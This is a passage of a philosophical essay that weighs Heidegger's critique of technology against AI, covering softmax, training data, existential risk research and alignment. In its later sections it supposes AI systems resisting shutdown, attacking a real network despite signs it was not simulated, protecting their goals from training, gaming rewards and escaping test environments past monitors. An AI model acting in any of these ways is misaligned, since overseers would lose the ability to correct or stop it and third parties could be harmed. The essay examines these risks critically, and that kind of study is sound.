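Here s<sub>i</sub> is the token's score, and exp raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. Suppose "heavy" has a score of 2 with "hammer", 1 with "too" and 0 with "the". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the weights in the middle row.

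| Temperature | "hammer" (score 2) | "too" (score 1) | "the" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Shakeri connects three features of this calculation with the They. Scores matter only in comparison with each other, so adding 100 to every score would leave the weights unchanged. The weights always add up to 1, so "hammer" can gain weight only if other words lose it. Every word also receives some weight on the same scale, so nothing can matter in a way that can't be compared. He reads a high temperature as levelling, in which the They reduces everything to averageness. A low temperature gives almost all the weight to one option, which he reads as idle talk that asserts the likeliest thing with complete conviction.

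### Testing the comparison with the They

Every probability distribution has these features. In a weather forecast, for example, the chances of rain, snow and sunshine also add up to 1 and sit on one scale. If this were enough to resemble the They, the forecast would resemble it too. Heidegger was describing people who adopt the standards of an anonymous public, and there is no such public in three scores.

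Shakeri's reading also has the problem that no temperature setting could count against it. He finds one fault when the weights are nearly equal and another when one weight is close to 1, and he describes everything in between as a range from the first fault to the second.

He also puts the temperature in the wrong place. His formula applies it to the attention weights, which determine how the model mixes information from the passage it is reading. The temperature that users can change normally applies to the output scores, from which the model chooses the next token. Applying it there improves the comparison at low temperatures, because always choosing the likeliest next token is fairly close to saying what "one" says. But at a very high temperature, every token becomes about equally likely and the model produces gibberish, which is the opposite of average public talk.

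Shakeri says he is offering an interpretive mapping and does not claim that softmax is the They or that a network can be anxious. He reads an architecture as one might read a novel or a painting, to help engineers notice assumptions they would otherwise miss. This answers the objection that softmax has no social life. But a good reading of a novel identifies something specific to that novel, and the features Shakeri identifies in a transformer are shared by any set of percentages.

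Other parts of Shakeri's paper fit Heidegger better. Suppose half of all carpenters want a 300-gram hammer and the rest want a 600-gram one. A program that must choose one weight to minimise the average squared error will choose 450 grams. The error is 22,500, compared with 45,000 for either 300 or 600 grams, but the chosen weight suits nobody. Shakeri calls this levelling, and here the word describes a real effect, since one average replaces two different preferences. He acknowledges that engineers have models that preserve both preferences. A language model can also do this, because it gives each possible next token its own probability.

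The most convincing counterpart to Heidegger's "They" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Shakeri thinks this produces the polite, average voice of the public. Real people supply the standard, as they do in Heidegger's account. Researchers could test Shakeri's claim by measuring whether answers become more alike after the training.

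Shakeri argues more broadly that technical improvements stay within enframing. To make a model fairer, for example, an engineer may minimise its errors while keeping some measured difference between two groups below a chosen limit. Shakeri considers this valuable, but says it turns justice into a quantity that people trade against accuracy. He contrasts it with giving people a right to human review or affected communities a part in the design. The contrast is useful because these measures are something other than better calculation. But researchers on algorithmic justice were already proposing them, and it is not obvious what Heidegger adds to their case.

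He proposes treating models as equipment, ready-to-hand like a hammer, rather than as failed imitations of people. The user supplies the purpose and bears the consequences, and a hallucination is a malfunction to repair rather than a lie. This is in tension with his advice to teachers that students should learn to ask who collected a dataset and what its categories leave out. People stop noticing a good hammer while they use it, and if they stopped noticing a model in the same way, they would also miss its hidden assumptions.

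### One essence for every technology

Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, dedicated a book to Heidegger in 1979 and later regretted it. He complained that for Heidegger "every technology ended up with exactly the same output or analysis", and he titled one chapter of *Heidegger's Technologies* "One Size Fits All". His favourite counterexample is musical instruments, which do not turn anything into standing-reserve. He founded postphenomenology, which studies how particular devices change what people perceive and do. Lagdameo (2023) explains that postphenomenology treats the idea of a single "technology" as an illusion.

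Ginev (2011), in a review of *Heidegger's Technologies*, replies on Heidegger's behalf that a list of exceptions misses the point. Heidegger was asking about the history of how things show up as anything at all, so a counterexample such as the violin cannot refute his answer. The reply is fair to Heidegger, but it leaves his account with little bearing on any particular machine. A hospital program that refuses care to expensive patients and one that finds tumours early both treat patients as data to process. Anyone who wants to ban the first and buy the second needs another standard. Thomson's free relation to technology does not separate the two, because it distinguishes between ways of using a system.

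Heidegger's own comparison of technologies went badly wrong in a 1949 lecture, when he called mechanised farming "in essence the same as the fabrication of corpses in gas chambers". Plunkett (2021), in *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as "Resource"*, follows the historian Peter Gordon in calling this a moral failure, since farming feeds people and the gas chambers murdered them. Plunkett argues that even if the two have something in common, it is "ethically bankrupt" to state the similarity without mentioning the difference.

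### The politics and the history behind the account

A more serious charge is that Heidegger's politics follow from his philosophy, and Plunkett gives evidence of how closely the two were connected. In notebooks from 1938 and 1939, Heidegger blamed Jews for the "empty rationality" of the technological age. In 1953 he published a lecture course that still contained the phrase "inner truth and greatness" about the Nazi movement, and he secretly added a remark that this truth and greatness lay in the encounter between technology and modern humanity. His praise of rootedness in the soil echoes the old slander against "wandering Jews".

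Thomson answers that Heidegger consistently opposed the Nazis' reduction of human beings to biology, and that his critique of enframing grew partly out of what he saw in their eugenics. This may be true of the eugenics, but it does not account for the notebooks. Plunkett leaves open whether someone could separate the ideas from the politics, and insists that the work still has to be done. Some of that work looks feasible, since the claim that training turns writing into stock does not depend on the idea of a rooted people or an enemy. A story of general decline, in which technology uproots everyone, is harder to separate from the politics.

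Hui has a different objection to the history. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, Hui (2016) uses "technics" for all human making and practice and reserves "technology" for a turn in modern Europe towards ever more automation, which led to enframing. He quotes a notebook in which Heidegger wrote of a universal thinking "coming from one source". Hui rejects this view and argues for technodiversity, the idea that different cultural practices make different technical systems possible. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Philosophy of Technology in China* (2017), he similarly accuses Marxists of looking for a universal solution in a very European theory.

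If Hui is right, Thomson's line from Descartes to Nietzsche is a local history, and other traditions might relate to AI differently. But Hui himself applies Heidegger's European concept to couriers, as an example of how apps now govern workers in all fields. Companies in China and the United States also build their language models on the same kind of network. Enframing may have started in one place and spread, which is compatible with Hui's account of its origin. To show that technodiversity is a practical option for AI, though, someone would have to build a system that differs in more than the language of its training text.

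### When a resource is the right thing to see

Plunkett credits Heidegger with one important insight, that people who see nature only as a resource miss values they can appreciate only by being receptive to what is there. He mentions turkeys bred to suit factory farms so closely that they can no longer reproduce on their own. But he faults Heidegger for ignoring the benefits of technology, which has helped lift billions of people out of poverty, and for ignoring how its benefits and burdens are distributed. He also reads the critique as resting on the idea that people should live in accordance with their essence, and he doubts this foundation because Heidegger never explains why we should go on being what we are instead of becoming something else.

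Plunkett suggests starting from values instead. A river can deserve admiration and also supply drinking water, and each calls for its own attitude. Asking how to share the water fairly requires seeing the river as a resource. Plunkett is writing about nature, but the point also applies to training data. Asking whether the company owes the carpenter something for her forum answer requires seeing that answer as a resource. Deciding what she is owed also requires remembering that she wrote it to help a beginner, because payment might not be what she wants.

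## Existential risk and alignment as calculative thinking

Sharing a river fairly and preventing a nuclear war both take calculation. In his 1955 Memorial Address, Heidegger warned of a technological attack on human nature "compared with which the explosion of the hydrogen bomb means little". He worried most about a future in which the bombs never go off and people survive, with their weapons and reactors under control, but calculation is the only kind of thinking they have left.

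Heidegger thought that the effort to prevent catastrophe could itself threaten what makes us human. Scientists in the 1950s were asking how to tame atomic energy so that it could not break out somewhere and destroy everything. People respond to each danger of this kind with more control, and each success makes control look like the only sensible response to anything. They might eventually stop asking what the control is for, and Heidegger considered that kind of reflection essential to being human.

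Heidegger's view that losing meditative thinking is a greater danger than the bomb is hard to defend, because extinction would end such thinking permanently, while survivors who had forgotten it might learn it again. His ranking makes sense only if the forgetting would last forever, or if a life of pure calculation is worse than no life at all. The first assumption fits badly with his own hope, borrowed from the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, that what can save us grows where the danger is.

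### Risk research as a search for control

*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, applies Heidegger's warning to the academic study of existential risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in the early 2000s, defining an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce what it could become.

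Researchers in this field write a great deal about particular technologies, but Hecker finds that they never ask what technology is. They often call a technology "dual-use", meaning people can use it for good or harm. On this view, if something goes wrong, somebody designed or used a tool badly, and the remedy is a better tool or a more careful user. Heidegger called this response technological behaviour.

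Hecker finds the same pattern in how these researchers think about natural disasters. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people who froze to death on top of wood they could have burned died of ignorance. By the same reasoning, if an asteroid wiped us out, the cause would be our failure to build something to deflect it. On this view, humanity's future is tied to the future of its technology, since only more technology can keep us alive.

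The charge of calculative thinking describes a habit of mind accurately, but it is a weak objection to research on AI risk. The need for control can be real, as when someone who is freezing needs a fire. Hecker grants that the search for control can come from an ordinary wish to survive, and criticises Heidegger for showing so little interest in survival. Heidegger classed attempts to understand the present in terms of "catastrophe, and destruction" as technological behaviour. If he was right, anyone who warned of a nuclear war would be making the mistake he described. His own warnings about technology would be open to the same charge, because they also describe a danger and a decline.

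Günther Anders, a former student of Heidegger's, spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He complained that Heidegger treated the horrors of the age as sent by destiny, and that "one does not oppose destining" (in Hecker's translation). Anders agreed that technology is more than a set of neutral tools, but he thought the urgent task was to save actual people. His example shows that someone can accept much of Heidegger's account of technology and still work to prevent extinction.

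*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory* (2021), criticises the same researchers from the standpoint of existentialism more broadly. It objects that none of them discusses what "existential" means. Existentialists regard mortality as a condition that shapes a life, whereas Bostrom treats it as a problem to be solved in a posthuman future. The chapter adopts Heidegger's idea that care for the world and for others is part of being human, but faults him for describing a Dasein that has no race, sex or parents and "doesn't eat". It adds that care can oppress people as well as help them.

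Unlike Heidegger, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* recommends a political response. It proposes collective decision-making on a planetary scale and attention to people who already live with danger because of racism or poverty, "without veering toward either salvation or apocalypse". It concedes that existential thought alone will not stop a catastrophe.

Bostrom defines his term clearly and has no obligation to discuss existentialism, but his definition raises a question that existentialists can help with. We can't decide whether humanity has lost most of its potential without saying what that potential is. If it includes the ability to ask what life is for, then a world in which nobody could ever again do anything but calculate would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Risk researchers could therefore list Heidegger's greater danger alongside nuclear weapons.

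### Doom and rescue

Thomson discusses the warnings that AI scientists issued in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nearly 35,000 people signed it, but the laboratories carried on. Thomson compares the letter with a petition of July 1945 in which the physicist Leo Szilard and other atomic scientists urged President Truman to show restraint with the bomb. Sixty-seven people signed the petition, and the military classified it as secret.

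A second statement in 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and almost all the leaders of AI development signed it. Thomson points out that people had signed the March letter for reasons ranging from copyright and job losses to the end of the world. He considers job losses and discrimination the real and immediate threats. One CV-screening program, for example, added points for mentioning baseball and deducted points for mentioning softball, because it had learned from a company that favoured men.

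The only evidence Thomson could find for apocalyptic fears about AI was that models sometimes develop abilities their programmers did not foresee. For example, GPT learned to write computer code without being explicitly trained to, but he notes that its training text included a huge amount of code.

He sees no evidence that AI systems invent their own ends, and he doubts that anything could motivate a system that cares about nothing to do so. He finds it more plausible that they might invent surprising subgoals to serve the ends people gave them. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, suggested that a system might make millions of copies of itself to learn faster, and divert electricity from hospitals to run them.

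This concession matters more than Thomson allows, because a machine with no ends of its own can still be dangerous if it pursues somebody else's by harmful means. The patients would lose their electricity whether the machine chose its final end or received it from a programmer.

Thomson also objects to the way many forecasters measure intelligence. They expect machines to overtake us because they place all minds on one scale, on which more connections and faster processing mean more intelligence. He thinks human intelligence has many forms, some of which cannot be quantified, so a sudden leap to superintelligence is far from inevitable. He is right that a single scale describes human abilities poorly. But a machine does not have to surpass people in every respect to overpower them. It might only need to be better at finding flaws in software, persuading people and making plans, just as a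 chess program can beat a grandmaster without being able to do anything else.

Thomson thinks the many films about machines destroying humanity suggest a "thanatological impulse", a hunger for nothingness. He connects it with the Christian expectation that history will end, and sees the fear of superintelligence as the latest version. Stories of tools that escape their master's control are many centuries older than the computer. In the second century, Lucian told of an apprentice who brings a magician's tools to life and cannot undo the spell.

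Thomson sees the same religious pattern in the hope that AI will rescue us. OpenAI aims to build a superintelligence that could solve humanity's problems better than humanity can, an ambition he calls "a barely displaced theological urge". He thinks that those who hope for rescue and those who fear doom both mistake intelligence for calculation that engineers can scale up. For a follower of Heidegger, the hope is also circular, because relying on a more powerful calculator deepens the condition people need saving from.

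This explanation may account for why people enjoy stories about the end of the world, but it does not establish whether a particular danger is real. People made films about nuclear war too, yet Thomson writes that our nuclear anxieties "neither can nor should fade away entirely". He credits generations of activists with turning that anxiety into a broad consensus against using the weapons. He could reply that everyone knows how a nuclear war would kill people, whereas the path from today's AI to catastrophe is unclear. That is a reasonable distinction, but it concerns the evidence and is unrelated to a death wish.

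His argument about rescue is better, at least against the grandest hopes for AI. A machine can find a vaccine once people have decided to prevent a disease. But "humanity's problems" include disagreements about how to live, and people cannot hand those to a machine without also letting it decide what counts as a solution. Hecker notices a related irony in risk research, where some writers see superintelligence as both the worst danger and the best protection against all the others.

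### Machines that cannot question their goals

Thomson mentions machines' lack of care as a reason to doubt that they would choose ends of their own. Shakeri concludes from it that machines cannot question the ends they have. He describes a manager who uses an algorithm to schedule her staff. Even if the numbers are good, she may feel that something is deeply wrong. In Heidegger's terms this feeling is anxiety, and it can lead her to ask whether she should be optimising the schedule at all. An AI system does not care about anything, so nothing prompts it to stop and ask this.

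Shakeri concludes that the alignment problem is a pseudo-problem. In his view, nobody can make a calculator care about human values, and engineers who turn values into targets have already misunderstood them. He thinks engineers should instead adjust the machine so that it reliably serves the person responsible for using it. Any decision with irreversible consequences, he argues, needs a human who can suffer from a mistake. He prefers releasement to moral "alignment", and he fears a hostile machine less than he fears that people will start to treat themselves as machines.

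Much of this is already part of alignment research, which is largely about making a system reliably serve the person responsible for it. Researchers find this hard. Putting a human in charge helps only if that person can tell what the system is doing, which is difficult when it takes thousands of steps.

Shakeri also finds a sign of carelessness in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a total reward G:

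G = r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>3</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the reward now, r<sub>1</sub> the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Shakeri says engineers include it to keep the sum finite, not to represent mortality, so the program in effect has "infinite lives" and nothing at stake.

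The formula does not support this contrast, because it describes a mortal agent equally well. If an agent has a probability γ of surviving each step, G is the total reward it can expect before it dies. The formula also shows how a program could act to preserve itself without caring about anything. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program earns a reward of 1 at every step. If it runs forever, G is 10. If someone switches it off after three steps, G is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A program that planned ahead to maximise G would therefore prevent the switch-off if it could. Whether training produces programs that plan this way is an empirical question, but such programs would be dangerous whether or not they cared about anything.

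Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone gave it that goal. In 2018, Hecker described this machine as an embodiment of calculative thinking, since it treats everything as standing-reserve. Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn thus becomes a premise of the argument for AI risk.

Hecker adds that "ontology-alignment" has to come before the alignment of values. A machine that represented the world only as arrangements of atoms would have to learn which of them were people before it could protect anyone. Language models have reduced this problem because they learn human categories from human writing. A model can now describe what a person is and explain why hurting one is wrong, but it is still unclear whether it will act accordingly.

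Suppose engineers ask a model to break into a practice network and tell it that everything it can reach is simulated, but they have mistakenly left it connected to the internet. The model finds signs that the computers it is attacking belong to a real company, but it discounts them and carries on.

Such a model would fit Shakeri's description of a system that does not step back from its task. It would also fit Thomson's distinction, since it would pursue an assigned end by means that nobody wanted. But risk researchers worry about just this kind of behaviour, so the lack of care is not reassuring.

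A model that reasoned about its own training would be harder to reconcile with Shakeri's view that AI systems can only optimise the objectives they receive. Such a model might infer that its answers during training will shape its later goals, and give answers that protect its current ones.

This would go further than optimising an objective, because the model would be treating its goals as something training could change, though it would not have to doubt them or invent new ones. A Heideggerian could say that the model was only imitating how people talk about their goals. Even if it were, a model that acted on such reasoning could make a mistake in its goals harder to correct.

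Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has long argued, like other risk researchers, that people could lose control to AI systems. They worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models may learn to exploit the grading.

This argument requires a capable system that keeps pursuing a score after the score no longer reflects what people wanted. The system need not be hostile or conscious. Shakeri similarly criticizes engineers who mistake a metric for the truth. He and Christiano would agree that a measure can displace what it was meant to measure, but Shakeri thinks the greater harm is to how people see themselves, while Christiano fears that people will lose control.

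Risk and alignment researchers seem rarely to answer Heidegger by name. The closest example Hecker reports is Worley, an alignment writer who argued in 2018 that an agent must be conscious before anyone can align it. Most risk and alignment researchers would probably answer that people have to survive before they can think in any way at all. Heidegger's followers need to address that answer because it appeals to something they also value.

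### What releasement would have people do

In Shakeri's account, data scientists who practise releasement would keep a critical distance from their models, treat metrics as tools, and sometimes decide not to deploy a system that works. A hospital could apply the same attitude to a diagnostic program. Before buying it, the managers would ask whether it helps doctors use their judgement or trains them to see patients as scores, and they might then change or refuse it. A government could keep automated prediction out of criminal sentencing, however accurate it became.

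These are real choices, and they go against the rule that Thomson thinks governs technological research, "You must because you can!" But people can reach the same decisions out of concern for human rights or ordinary caution. The 2023 letter called for this kind of restraint without mentioning releasement. It also asked whether we should automate fulfilling jobs and build minds that might replace us. Those are questions about ends, so people who warn of existential risk are not always limited to the calculative thinking that Hecker describes.

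Releasement is less helpful to a laboratory that has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a new model breaks out of its test environment once in 10,000 runs, and customers will run it a million times a day. If the rate stays the same, the laboratory should expect about 100 breakouts a day, or about one if a monitor stops 99 out of every 100. Someone has to decide whether one a day is acceptable and who should check the figures. The advice to leave room for the incalculable is the same whether the laboratory expects one breakout a day or 100.

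A Heideggerian can reply by questioning this demand for a measure. Someone who calculates how many accidents to allow has already assumed that the laboratory should release the model. Thomson explains that Heidegger distrusted the expectation that philosophy must be immediately useful, because he traced it to the same drive to optimise everything. In 1951 Heidegger told his students that humanity had perhaps for centuries "acted too much and thought too little".

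The reply is right that we cannot use a failure rate to decide whether anyone should build such a model, but we still need a measure. A laboratory that releases the model without setting a limit still accepts some number of breakouts, without knowing how many. A government that wants to ban the release also has to specify which models the ban covers and how inspectors will recognise them.

Thomson denies that Heidegger was making excuses for inaction. On his reading, people should still fix the problems they can, but Heidegger wanted to free them from the belief that control is the only meaningful response to technology. In a footnote, Thomson concedes that a disease's symptoms may kill the patient before doctors find its cause, and that Heidegger paid too little attention to this possibility. He recommends treating the symptoms and the cause at the same time. Doing that with AI would require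 calculation, because people would have to find out which symptoms are likely to kill and how soon.
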